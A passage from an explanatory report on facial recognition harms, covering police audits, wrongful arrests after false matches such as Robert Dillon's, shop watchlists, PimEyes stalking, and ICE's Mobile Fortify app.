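- some users uploaded blurred pictures, or pictures with several faces in them;
- forces had kept custody images that they should have deleted.

These findings undermine the Home Office's reassurance, because human review is supposed to protect people from a biased algorithm and some reviewers did not know a match needed checking. The inspectors did not suggest that this was typical. "A small number of cases" is not a rate, and poor records would make one hard to calculate. CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, reports in its account of the inspection, *Facial recognition technology* (2026), that police do not always log their searches, so someone could become a suspect without any record of why.

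Police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 percent returned at least one possible match. That is higher than the 56 percent that forces had fought to restore, though the two figures may not cover the same databases. Neither figure measures how often a suggested match was the right person.

The inspectorate's criticisms carry more weight because it wants the police to use facial recognition searches more. In 2025 it had urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches and to check images against the available databases before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the NPCC, welcomed the inspectorate's recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities".

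Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that, in the ICO's audits, police forces complied with data protection law better in live deployments than in retrospective searches. A plausible reason is that a live deployment is a planned public event, while one officer can run a retrospective search at a desk in a few minutes. But Essex Police paused its live deployments after finding possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

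In some cases the disparity comes from officers' choices about whom to scan. South Wales Police can photograph someone with a smartphone and search for their face on the spot. People from ethnic minorities made up 24 percent of those scanned this way in 2025, compared with 7 percent of the local population and 11 percent of people arrested, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). The numbers are small, at 257 adults and 14 children, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The dual-use defence is right here, because officers picked the person before the software did anything, so a perfect algorithm would not have narrowed the gap. The force said it was reviewing its approach.

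### The New York audit

New York's police department (NYPD) has a clear rule that a facial recognition match is only an investigative lead, not probable cause for an arrest. In a report released on 17 November 2026, the city's Department of Investigation examined how well the NYPD controls its facial recognition searches. The NYPD largely complied with the city's law on disclosing surveillance technology but had weaknesses in training, oversight and record keeping, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*.

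The department's Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 facial recognition analyses in 2025, and supervisors did not review about a third of them. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) gives the number of unreviewed analyses as 8,700. A missing review does not mean that the match was wrong, and the experiments on human reviewers suggest that a second look would have caught only some of the errors. But an organisation cannot answer its critics by pointing to a safeguard that it skips thousands of times a year.

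CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) reports that investigators had also broken department policy by searching with publicly available photos of well-known people as stand-ins. *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019), by Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law, describes an earlier case in New York. Detectives had a poor picture of a man stealing beer, thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, and searched with a photo of Harrelson instead. Even an excellent algorithm will then return the people who look most like Harrelson, so developers can't fix the problem by improving the matching. The detectives are mainly to blame, though a developer could build its product to record the source of each photo used in a search.

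The investigators made 17 recommendations, and the NYPD said it was reviewing the report. Nadia Shihata, the commissioner of investigation, said there was room to strengthen "transparency and control", which understates the findings. The Legal Aid Society, which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, said the findings confirmed its concerns.

### Rite Aid and the shop watchlists

The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of its shops from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of stealing or causing other trouble. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused it of using the technology recklessly. Staff had put tens of thousands of people on a watchlist, often using poor-quality pictures from CCTV or phones. When a camera reported a match, employees might follow customers around the shop, order them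 to leave or call the police.

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's system produced thousands of false matches. One entry on the watchlist set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops within five days, in cities as far apart as New York and Seattle. After another false match, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more likely in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and Rite Aid had put the cameras disproportionately in such areas. White people were the largest group in the areas around about 80 percent of all its shops, but they were not the largest group around about 60 percent of the shops with facial recognition.

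Responsibility was divided here too. According to the FTC, Rite Aid did not test the software's accuracy before using it, train its staff properly or track how often matches were wrong. But one of its suppliers had sold it the system under a contract that disclaimed any warranty of accuracy.

Rite Aid settled, so no court tested the evidence. It agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years and to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. It disagreed with the allegations, which it said concerned a pilot in a limited number of shops that had ended more than three years earlier. The case shows that a regulator can use ordinary consumer law to hold a company to account for how it uses the technology, which is the approach that makers who blame the user would recommend. But this can be slow, as the order came three years after Rite Aid switched off the system,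 which had run for eight years.

British shops have made a different kind of mistake. Staff at a Sainsbury's in south London told Warren Rajah to leave after the system issued an alert about somebody else. Sainsbury's and its supplier, Facewatch, both blamed the employees for approaching the wrong man. A B&M shop in Cardiff barred Byron Long, accusing him of stealing £75 of goods on an earlier visit, but CCTV showed that he had paid for a £7 packet of cat treats. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) reports that Facewatch again blamed human error.

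Facewatch may well be right that the matching worked in both cases. But accurate matching makes a false accusation like the one against Long worse, because the software will recognise the innocent man each time he comes back. Facewatch also runs the list of accused people, and Rajah had to send the company his passport and a photograph of his face to establish that he was not on it. Facewatch could require better evidence before adding an accusation and provide a quicker way to remove one.

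### Arrests and solved cases

There is also good evidence that the technology helps police find people. By 2026 the Met had made more than 2,100 arrests after live alerts. More than 1,000 of the first 1,400 or so led to a charge or caution.

The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study which found that identifying someone took about fourteen days without retrospective facial recognition and typically minutes with it. One of the Home Office's examples is Craig Walters, who attacked a woman after following her off a bus. Police searched with CCTV images, including some from the bus, and arrested him within 48 hours. A court jailed him for life in 2021.

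These successes show that facial recognition searches can help, but not how often, because the Home Office naturally picks its best cases. Even a success rate as low as Scotland's could make the searches worthwhile, since each one costs little. If 2 percent of the UK's 291,341 searches produced a useful lead, that would be nearly 6,000 leads a year. Whether those leads justify the wrong ones depends on what happens to the people wrongly identified, which police seldom record.

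Arrest totals also don't show how much the cameras added, because police would have found some of the 2,100 people anyway, and the officers standing beside the cameras could have been doing other work. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that the Met has credited the technology with contributing to a fall in London's murders. Murder rates change for many reasons, so a fall in one city after the police adopt a technology is weak evidence that the technology caused it.

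### Arrest disparities and violent crime in US cities

Comparing many cities is a better way to look for effects on crime. Thaddeus Johnson, a criminologist at Georgia State University and former police officer, has done this twice with colleagues, and both sides of the dispute cite the results.

*Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (2022) compared police departments in 1,136 cities. Those that used facial recognition had larger gaps between the arrest rates of Black and white people, after adjusting for other differences between the cities. Johnson and colleagues suggested several possible reasons, including too few Black faces in the training data, officers' biases and their excessive trust in the software.

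This is only a correlation, and departments that already made many arrests in Black neighbourhoods may have been keener to buy the software. Johnson and colleagues also could not see which arrests had involved a facial recognition search. Since police use the software in only a small share of arrests, it would need a large effect on those cases to shift a whole city's totals.

*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024) used a stronger design. Johnson and colleagues followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and compared changes in violent crime between cities that had adopted facial recognition and cities that had not yet done so. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between cities, such as one always having been more violent than another, and trends that affect all cities equally. After adoption, rates of serious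 violence and homicide were lower than expected from the comparison cities. Cities that adopted the software earlier saw larger reductions. The researchers found no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent crime.

That is the best evidence so far that the technology reduces crime, but it has weaknesses. The cities were not chosen at random, and a department that buys facial recognition may be modernising in other ways at the same time, such as adding cameras or hiring analysts. The estimate for the software would then include the effects of those changes. The method can also mislead when effects grow over time, as Johnson and colleagues found they did, because early adopters then become a poor comparison for later ones. A record that a department has the software also does not show how often the department uses it or at what threshold.

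The two studies are compatible because the first covered arrests in general and the second covered arrests for violence, where police have less discretion over whom to pursue. Facial recognition could help solve murders and also widen the racial gap in arrests for shoplifting, if police use it for both. A city could try to keep most of the benefit by allowing searches only for serious crimes, although neither study tested such a rule.

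## Wrongful arrests after false matches

A false match leads to jail only if an investigator accepts it and, usually, a prosecutor and a judge approve a warrant. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on Robert Dillon's behalf, describes almost day by day how this happened to him. No court has yet tested its allegations, but they draw heavily on the police's own reports.

### From a photographed screen to a night in jail

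Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 whether she wanted to leave with him. She refused and called her mother, and he left. The next morning an officer found him on the restaurant's CCTV and photographed the screen with his phone. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera, and photographing a screen loses more detail.

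The restaurant's manager told Scott O'Connell, the lead investigator, that the man was a regular customer. He had apparently ordered online or through an app, so McDonald's may have had his phone number, email address or payment details. According to the complaint, the police never asked for those records or for footage of his earlier visits. O'Connell sent the phone pictures to neighbouring agencies instead.

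Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the images through facial recognition software. On 15 December he reported "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. The complaint alleges that Walters did not mention how many other candidates the search had returned, how they had scored, or that a similarity score is not the probability that the match is correct.

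The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) says the search used Florida's statewide system, FACES, which the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs. FACES held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. The amended complaint, filed a month later, no longer names the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant and alleges only that Walters used a facial recognition database. If it was FACES, the algorithm came from Idemia, whose newer software did well on clear photographs in the UK's laboratory tests.

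O'Connell called Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon remembers saying that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. He says O'Connell replied that he was "convinced" it was Dillon. O'Connell did not note the call in the case file.

In January 2024 O'Connell requested a photo lineup and a search of automatic number plate readers. Another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant manager, who picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100 percent sure, though she had been busy that night and had not heard everything the man said to the girl. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl. The plate search found neither of Dillon's vehicles anywhere in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. He could still have been there, using another car or a road without a camera, but the plate search, unlike the lineup, did not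 depend on what he looked like.

The case file then has no entries for six months. On 31 July O'Connell applied for a warrant, citing the 93 percent match and the manager's identification. He left out the number plate search, Dillon's denial and scar, the distance to Dillon's home, the poor quality of the pictures and the manager's statement that the culprit was a regular. A judge signed the warrant the next day.

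A deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August 2024. He spent the night in jail, then borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, and it took nearly a year to remove the arrest from his record. He sued in June 2026. The defendants are now the city, O'Connell, Walters and Jacksonville's sheriff.

### Similar arrests elsewhere

The table compares Dillon's case with six others.

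| Person and place | What police relied on | What they failed to check | Time held | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Dillon, Florida, 2024 | "93%" match, one lineup | Whether he could be a regular customer 300 miles from home | One night | Charges dropped, suit pending |
| Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020 | Match, one lineup | Whether an eyewitness recognised him; the woman shown the lineup had only seen the video | About 30 hours | City paid $300,000 |
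| Randal Quran Reid, Georgia, on a Louisiana warrant, 2022 | Match | Whether he had ever been to Louisiana | Six days | Sued for malicious prosecution |
| Kimberlee Williams, Oklahoma, on Maryland warrants, 2021 | Match, officers' own comparison | Whether she had been in Maryland | Six months | Charges dropped |
| Angela Lipps, Tennessee, on a Fargo warrant, 2025 | Match | Bank records placing her in Tennessee | About six months | Charges dropped, $10 million suit pending |
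| Jalil Richardson, North Carolina, on a Jacksonville warrant, 2026 | "85%" match, two lineups | Timecards placing him at work 400 miles away | 83 days | Charges dropped |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio, Kentucky, 2024 | Match | Whether he was at the bank | Not reported | Judge let his suit proceed |

These false matches came from more than one product. Detroit's search ran on a Michigan State Police system supplied by the contractor DataWorks Plus, and Louisiana's reportedly used Clearview AI. In Kimberlee Williams's case, the police did not know whose software it was. A bank investigator had emailed a picture of a fraudster to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on it ran a search and sent back Williams's name. Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, report that the investigator told police in one county about the software but told police in two others only that Williams had been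 "recognized".

Richardson's case came from the same sheriff's office that ran the search for Dillon. After a man unknowingly bought a stolen car outside a supermarket, police compared CCTV of the seller with photographs of other people. Richardson spent 33 days in custody in North Carolina and 50 in Jacksonville. By the time prosecutors dropped the case, he had lost his job, car and home, according to Gizmodo's *AI Facial Recognition Software Leads to False Arrests, Ruined Lives in Florida*. Jacksonville officers also wrongly accused a third man, called "Nick" in Payne's investigation, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026). The case cost him $45,000 and led to a court-ordered separation from his daughter.

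Police could have caught some false matches just by looking at the person they arrested. Yu and Wessler note that Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police arrested in 2019, had tattoos covering his arms, unlike the man in the picture. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when the same department arrested her in 2023. Trevis Williams, arrested in New York in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results, which pointed to somebody else.

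A false facial recognition match also led British police to arrest Alvi Choudhury in Southampton in January 2026. Two months earlier, forces had told the National Police Chiefs' Council that they knew of no wrongful arrests from searches of the Police National Database.

### How many cases there are

The ACLU's count of known wrongful arrests in the United States reached 15 in June 2026. Yu and Wessler had listed 14 in April, and Richardson's case surfaced soon afterwards. Besides the people already mentioned, Yu and Wessler's list includes Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis, Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland, Jason Killinger in Reno, Javier Lorenzano-Nunez in Phoenix and Beau Burgess in Orlando. The list did not include Osorio, and the case of "Nick" became known only in September, so the total is now at least 17.

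Other organisations count differently. The Federation of American Scientists gave a figure of at least nine in March 2026. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, mentions Jason Vernau, who is not on the ACLU's list. Miami police jailed him for three days over an alleged cheque fraud.

The ACLU's count doubled in about two years, from seven cases in 2024 to the 14 on the April list, partly because old cases came to light. Gatlin's arrest took more than three years to become public, and Kimberlee Williams's took nearly five. The 14 arrests are spread fairly evenly, with one to three in each year from 2019 to 2025, so the higher count does not mean that wrongful arrests doubled.

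Nobody can calculate an error rate from the count, because US police forces do not have to report how many searches they run, how many lead to an arrest and how many of those arrests are mistakes. New York's Intelligence Division alone ran about 26,000 analyses in 2025. If the 17 known cases in seven years were the only ones, that would be an excellent record for national use on that scale.

The known wrongful arrests are almost certainly not the only ones. The Washington Post, in a January 2025 investigation reproduced by the AI Incident Database, called the total "impossible to know". Police and prosecutors rarely disclose that they used the software, and at the time only seven states had laws explicitly requiring them to. To appear on the ACLU's list, a person has to find out about the search, prove that the match was wrong and interest a lawyer or reporter. Most of the known victims had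 unusually good evidence, such as a timecard from another state. Someone who lived near the crime and was at home alone would have much more trouble proving the match wrong. An innocent person who accepted a plea bargain would probably never be counted, nor would someone police questioned and released.

Willie Allen Lynch's case shows how hard it can be to establish whether a match was false. In 2015 Jacksonville detectives searched FACES with a poor photograph of a man selling $50 worth of crack cocaine. The software gave Lynch a low score, but an analyst sent the officers his picture and criminal history as the likely culprit. Lynch said they had the wrong man. According to the ACLU's complaint, the analyst testified that she did not understand how the algorithm worked, and detectives conceded that they had never received the other candidates' photographs. Lynch could not get enough information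 before trial to challenge the search, so his case cannot be counted as either a false match or a correct one.

For *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his freedom*, Action News Jax asked the sheriff's office and prosecutors whether inaccurate matches had led to other cases being dismissed. The sheriff's office said it was working on an answer, and the prosecutors had not replied.

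### What the cases show about race

Most of the known victims are Black. In 2024 the ACLU of Minnesota said that nearly all the victims in the seven cases then known were Black. In April 2026 Yu and Wessler said that "most" of the victims in 14 cases were Black, but did not give an exact number. The share has fallen as cases involving white people, including Kimberlee Williams, have come to light.

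Eight of 14 is 57 percent, still far above the Black share of the US population, about 14 percent. If everyone had an equal chance of a wrongful arrest, a share at least this high would occur about once in 5,000 times. So Black Americans very probably face a greater risk of this kind of arrest, unless their cases are much more likely to become public.

It is harder to tell how much of that risk comes from the software. The people police search for are not a random sample of the population, and the person they wrongly identify usually resembles the suspect in race as well as in other ways. If half of all searches were for Black suspects, at least eight of 14 victims would be Black about 40 percent of the time even with an unbiased algorithm. Three of the 14 arrests were in Detroit, where more than three-quarters of residents are Black. The make-up of the mugshot collections also matters, as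 does how readily officers and witnesses accept a lookalike of another race.

The laboratory tests are therefore much better evidence of racial bias in the algorithms than the arrests are. The arrests show, as the tests cannot, that people go to jail because of false matches, including white people. Removing the racial differences in error rates would not have helped Dillon or Lipps.

### The reply that a match is only a lead

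Police agencies and the industry's defenders generally answer that facial recognition gives investigators a lead, and that an officer who treats the lead as proof has misused the technology. This argument applies the dual-use defence to a single search. After Dillon sued, the Pinellas sheriff's office said that results "are never 'matches'" and that the Jacksonville Beach officer had been wrong to treat one alone as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Jacksonville's sheriff, T. K. Waters, said he would probably "kick you out of my office" for trying to do so. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, also faults the police for treating candidates as probable cause.

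This criticism of the officers is right. Under Jacksonville Beach's written policy, results were already "strictly investigative leads", and O'Connell had evidence against the match that he did not give the judge. But everyone involved can blame somebody else. The Pinellas office blamed the local police. The local police said the decision on a warrant was "solely" for the prosecutors, who had relied on the application the police wrote. The sheriff whose own sergeant had reported a "93% match" said that was not how it worked.

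The reply also depends on police being able to confirm a lead by the usual means, most commonly a lineup. In Richardson's case, two judges had found probable cause, and the sheriff's office argued that the software was "certainly not the only tool" because the buyer of the stolen car and his brother had both picked Richardson from photographs.

Most of this evidence depends on the same search. The software picks someone because he looks like the culprit. Police then surround his photograph with others chosen to resemble him rather than the culprit, so he is likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the set. An honest witness looking for the man she remembers will therefore tend to choose him. Students in the lineup experiment described earlier made this mistake more often when the lookalike came from a larger gallery.

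Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software's candidate has a 10 percent chance of being the culprit, and that a witness picks the culprit 60 percent of the time when he is in the lineup. If she would pick an ordinary innocent suspect only 5 percent of the time, her picking the candidate raises the chance that he is guilty from 10 to 57 percent. If she would pick an innocent close lookalike 30 percent of the time, the chance rises to only 18 percent. The second identification in Richardson's case would add even less if the two brothers shared the same mistaken impression. The lineup has some value, but much less than an officer or judge would normally give it.

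| | Ordinary innocent suspect | Close lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the candidate is guilty, before the lineup | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the witness picks him if he is guilty | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that she picks him if he is innocent | 5% | 30% |
| Chance that he is guilty, once she has picked him | 57% | 18% |

Timecards, bank records and number plate readers are better checks than a lineup because they can help show where a suspect was, and the software did not select anyone by location. A policy that only requires officers to confirm a match does not distinguish between these checks. Jacksonville Beach's policy required the agency's "own identity determination", and the complaint plausibly argues that an officer could think a lineup satisfied it.

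More than half of the ACLU's 15 cases involved a lineup of this kind. The complaint overstates the pattern by calling it "materially identical" in every case, since the officers who sought Kimberlee Williams compared the pictures themselves instead of using a lineup. But their comparison has the same flaw as a lineup, because it also relies on resemblance.

Police in at least 11 states have now made this mistake, so blaming one detective is not a sufficient explanation. UK inspectors also found officers relying too heavily on matches. Detroit police arrested Woodruff more than two years after national newspapers had reported Robert Williams's arrest. By then, any developer selling to the police could foresee that some officers would treat a likeness as an identification, whatever the manual told them.

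Developers could help prevent wrongful arrests by designing software to reject pictures with too few pixels between the eyes, avoid showing scores as percentages, print a warning on every result, and keep the full list of candidates for the defence. A system that rejected a shadowy photograph of a screen would never have given O'Connell Dillon's name, though none of these measures would have forced him to tell the judge about the number plates.

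Some marketing also undercuts the claim that a match is only a lead. Eyal Press's New Yorker article, reposted by Reader Supported News as *Does AI Lead Police to Ignore Contradictory Evidence?*, reports that one company with billions of images from the internet promised police that its software was "100% accurate across all demographic groups". An officer who believes that has little reason to look for an alibi. Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project, quoted by Biometric Update, said nobody has independently tested the software as police typically use it.

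### Who has paid

Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 without admitting liability. Under the settlement, Detroit officers may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup. Indiana has put a similar rule into law. Such a rule would have blocked the warrant for Dillon, since O'Connell had no other evidence.

Courts have yet to decide most of the other claims. In November 2026 S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, refused to dismiss Osorio's suit against the detective who had him arrested. Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also held that the detective did not have immunity at this stage. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling does not decide whether he is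 liable, or how a court would treat a match backed up by a lineup, which is more common.

Lipps sued Fargo and the detective, Lucas Heck, in September. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that the police at first denied doing anything wrong. In March the chief at the time admitted errors and apologised to the community, but not to Lipps. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that the city has since asked the judge to dismiss the case.

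Officers have seldom faced visible consequences. Jacksonville Beach promoted O'Connell to corporal less than six weeks after prosecutors dropped the charges against Dillon. The complaint alleges that the department did not investigate the arrest or retrain anyone, and that the sheriff's office took no action over Walters's handling of the search. WIVK's *Tennessee Woman Sues Fargo, Former Detective After Wrongful Arrest* (2026) describes Heck as a former detective, but there is no public indication that he left because of the case.

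No developer is known to have been held liable for any of these arrests. Dillon, Lipps and Osorio are suing police officers or the public bodies that employ them, not software companies. This is weak evidence about whether the companies deserve blame. Dillon's claims rest on a federal civil rights law that applies to people exercising government power, which generally does not include a company that only sold the police a product. Anyone suing a developer over a defective product would have to show that the software caused the arrest, and the company could answer that the officer should have checked the match.

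## Harm from software that identifies people correctly

A more accurate algorithm might have kept Robert Dillon out of jail, but it would not help a woman who has moved to another city to escape a violent partner, because she is in danger when the software identifies her correctly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 stalkers each upload a photograph of a woman to a face search engine. A weak engine leads 300 of them to the right woman and 200 to someone who resembles her. A strong engine leads 900 to the right woman and 10 to someone else. The strong engine makes fewer false matches and misses fewer true ones, but it helps three times as many stalkers find the woman they are looking for.

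The dual-use defence is more plausible for correct identifications than for false matches. A face search engine does the same thing for a stalker as for a woman looking for stolen pictures of herself, and only their purposes differ. But some makers have done much more than others to make harmful uses easy.

### Stalking and exposure through face search engines

PimEyes works well enough to be dangerous. In 2022 the New York Times tested it on a dozen of its journalists, with their consent. PimEyes found pictures of all of them, even when they wore sunglasses or a mask in the search photo, according to the Star Tribune. Some of the journalists had never seen the pictures before.

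A 2021 Washington Post article, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, reports that the site's subscribers routinely offered on 4chan and other anonymous forums to search for any face and post the results. Almost all the photographs were of young women and girls, and came from social media or dating profiles or were taken secretly. Aaron DeVera, a security researcher, said the searchers often wanted more personal details "so they can creep on them further".

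One user posted a collage titled "Complete Exposure", with a woman's name. It included pictures of her in the middle-school classroom where she taught, her driving licence, her wedding announcement, and her house and its address. The Post could not tell whether all the pictures came from PimEyes searches, or even whether they all showed the same woman. The evidence on stalking generally shows people looking for women they want to harass, but seldom what they did next.

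The company's own figures don't show how common this is. Its owner told NPR that people had overstated the abuse, because its detection tools had intercepted only a few hundred cases (Allyn (2023), in *'Too dangerous'*). By his later count, PimEyes intercepted 7,414 searches in the first ten months of 2025. Malwarebytes' *Face search engine PimEyes stops searches of children’s faces* (2023) reports about 118,000 searches a day. If the number of searches stayed the same, PimEyes stopped roughly one in 5,000. That rate measures how often its filters act, and the share of searches for strangers could be far higher.

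Some of what PimEyes sells is more useful for finding other people than for finding oneself. In 2021 a $29.99 subscription allowed 25 searches a day, and the site's price calculator went up to 100 million searches a month. *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* (Köver, 2026) reports that PimEyes now offers Germans up to 75 searches a day for €32.90 a month. Hardly anyone needs to look for their own face 75 times a day, though a firm that protects many clients' pictures might need that many searches. PimEyes can also choose to restrict searches. In October 2023 it announced that it had begun blocking searches for children's faces.

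The best-documented harm came from a search that PimEyes permits. In February 2022 Cher Scarlett, a software engineer, uploaded pictures of herself and found explicit photographs from 2005, when she was 19. She says that people had coerced her into sexual acts on camera, and she had not known the pictures were online. Metz reports in *She thought a dark moment in her past was forgotten* that Scarlett asked PimEyes in March to remove her from its results, and that on 5 April it confirmed it had. On 19 May, with Scarlett's permission, Metz searched with one of the old photographs and still found explicit images.

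PimEyes's owner replied that the problem was the photographs and the people who had uploaded them. Those people are certainly more to blame than he is. But Scarlett had changed her surname, so an employer searching for her name would probably not have found the pictures. PimEyes let anyone with a recent photograph of her find them in a few searches. It also charged $89.99 to $299.99 a month for a plan that let subscribers hide results, which Scarlett called "essentially extortion". The owner disagreed, pointing to a free removal tool that the site did not advertise prominently, and refunded her $299.99.

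PimEyes's rule against searching for other people without their consent would also prevent some of the site's better uses. One technology executive told the Times that he used it to identify people who harassed him on Twitter under false names. Conor Nolan, a photo researcher in London, used it to look for members of the mob that attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, and one of his first searches led to a suspect's old mugshot. Accepting only live selfies, as suggested earlier, would end these searches along with the stalking. That loss seems acceptable in the Capitol case, since the FBI can run its own searches, but it is more serious for someone facing anonymous harassment that the police will not investigate.

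FaceCheck.ID, a rival, invites people to search for others. It asks them to upload "a person of interest" and promises to find the person's social media profiles, presenting this as protection against romance scammers and violent criminals. A woman who checks a man before a first date has a good reason to use it, but he could run the same search on her and learn where she works. PimEyes's rule reflects a choice about how to present a face search engine, since FaceCheck.ID made the opposite choice with much the same technology.

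Governments can also adopt public search tools. The Moscow start-up NtechLab launched one, FindFace, before PimEyes existed. By 2021 the Russian authorities were using the company's software to track opposition activists, journalists and protesters through Moscow's cameras.

### Naming masked immigration officers

Activists have used PimEyes to identify masked ICE officers in the United States. Ng reports in *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?* that the ICE List had named about 20 of them by August 2025. Dominick Skinner, who runs the project from the Netherlands, takes a screenshot from a video of an arrest. If at least 35 percent of the face is visible, an AI tool generates a guess at the rest. Volunteers then upload the generated face to PimEyes and similar sites, which often lead them to a social media profile.

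This method can also harm people by misidentifying them. If the AI tool draws the wrong chin, PimEyes will search for people with that chin. Skinner said that about 60 percent of the results led to the wrong person's profile, and that volunteers used another process to check each one before publishing a name. ICE did not comment on whether the published names were correct. Anyone the project wrongly named would face anger meant for an officer, much as the men in the police cases faced charges meant for somebody else. Georgetown researchers found in 2019 that police departments had also searched with altered pictures and artists' sketches.

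When the identification is right, the harm depends on what people do with the name. Skinner publishes no addresses and discourages others from doing so, but concedes that a name is enough to find one. ICE says that the lists endanger officers and their families. Identifying an officer is still easier to justify than identifying a stranger on a train, because an officer uses public power and people need to know whom to complain about. A visible badge number would let people complain without leading anyone to the officer's home.

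Politicians who otherwise disagree in this dispute share the unease. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, said that officers "don't deserve to be hunted online by activists using AI". Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat who wants immigration officers to identify themselves clearly, has "serious concerns" about facial recognition whether police or activists use it, according to an aide. Senator Marsha Blackburn's letters to PimEyes showed that she objects only to the public's use of it.

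Skinner's tool generated the faces, and PimEyes matched them against its index. Other sources soon supplied far more names. The ICE List had 2,000 by January 2026, when a leak of government data more than tripled its database, according to Migrant Insider. This supports the owner's claim that officers' names would come out without PimEyes. However, a leak exposes whoever is in the leaked files, while a face search can identify the officer in a video of a particular arrest.

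### Mobile Fortify

Immigration agents were also using facial recognition on the public. In June 2025 the technology news site 404 Media revealed that ICE had a phone app called Mobile Fortify, and that an internal email told officers to use it on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know". The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* summarises a government privacy document on how the app works. An agent photographs someone, and the app sends the picture to a system that Customs and Border Protection uses to check travellers. If the system finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingertips and search the government's largest biometric database.

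The app draws on records from the State Department, CBP, the FBI and the states, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*. The Biggish's *DHS facial recognition app scans citizens without consent, lacks identity verification capability* identifies the matching software as NEC's NeoFace and puts the number of face images at 1.2 billion rather than 200 million, presumably because it counts more databases. Wired reported that agents had used the app in the field 100,000 times by February 2026. The people they scan, who may be citizens, cannot decline, and the government keeps their photographs for 15 years even when nothing matches.

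#### Two wrong names in Oregon

During a raid in Oregon in 2025, an agent scanned a handcuffed woman's face with a facial recognition app, moved her head and scanned her again. The app returned two different names, both wrong, according to a CBP official's testimony described in 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. Anyone who saw both names could tell that at least one was wrong, but an agent who stopped after the first scan would have had no such warning.

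ICE's position makes such errors more dangerous. The agency told members of Congress that a match is a "definitive" determination of someone's immigration status. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said officials had told the committee that an officer may ignore a birth certificate if the app says the person is an alien. American police departments with a written policy generally say a match is only a lead. According to *Mobile Fortify*, an encyclopedia article, immigration officers held a US citizen they believed was in the country illegally, said he "could be deported based on biometric confirmation of his identity", and then released him.

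Even excellent software can return the wrong person when it searches a collection this large. The best algorithms in NIST's 2021 tests had a false match rate of one in five billion. At that rate, by the formula given earlier, about 4 percent of searches for someone who is not among 200 million images would return a wrong person, and about 21 percent with 1.2 billion images. These rough figures could be too high, because the app may search only part of the collection and many of the images show the same people. They could also be too low, because NIST used mugshots, which are usually better than photographs taken in the street during an arrest.

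#### Scanning citizens and observers

If NEC had fixed all of this and the app never gave a wrong name, the woman in Oregon and the citizen would have been better off, or at least correctly identified. But agents could still scan anyone they met. 404 Media's *ICE and CBP Agents Are Scanning Peoples' Faces on the Street* describes a video, apparently from Chicago, in which agents stopped two young men on bicycles. One said he was born in the United States but had no identity document with him. A perfect app could quickly confirm his citizenship and might even spare him a night in custody. The government would still keep his photograph until he was in his thirties, and agents might make more such stops because the app made them easier.

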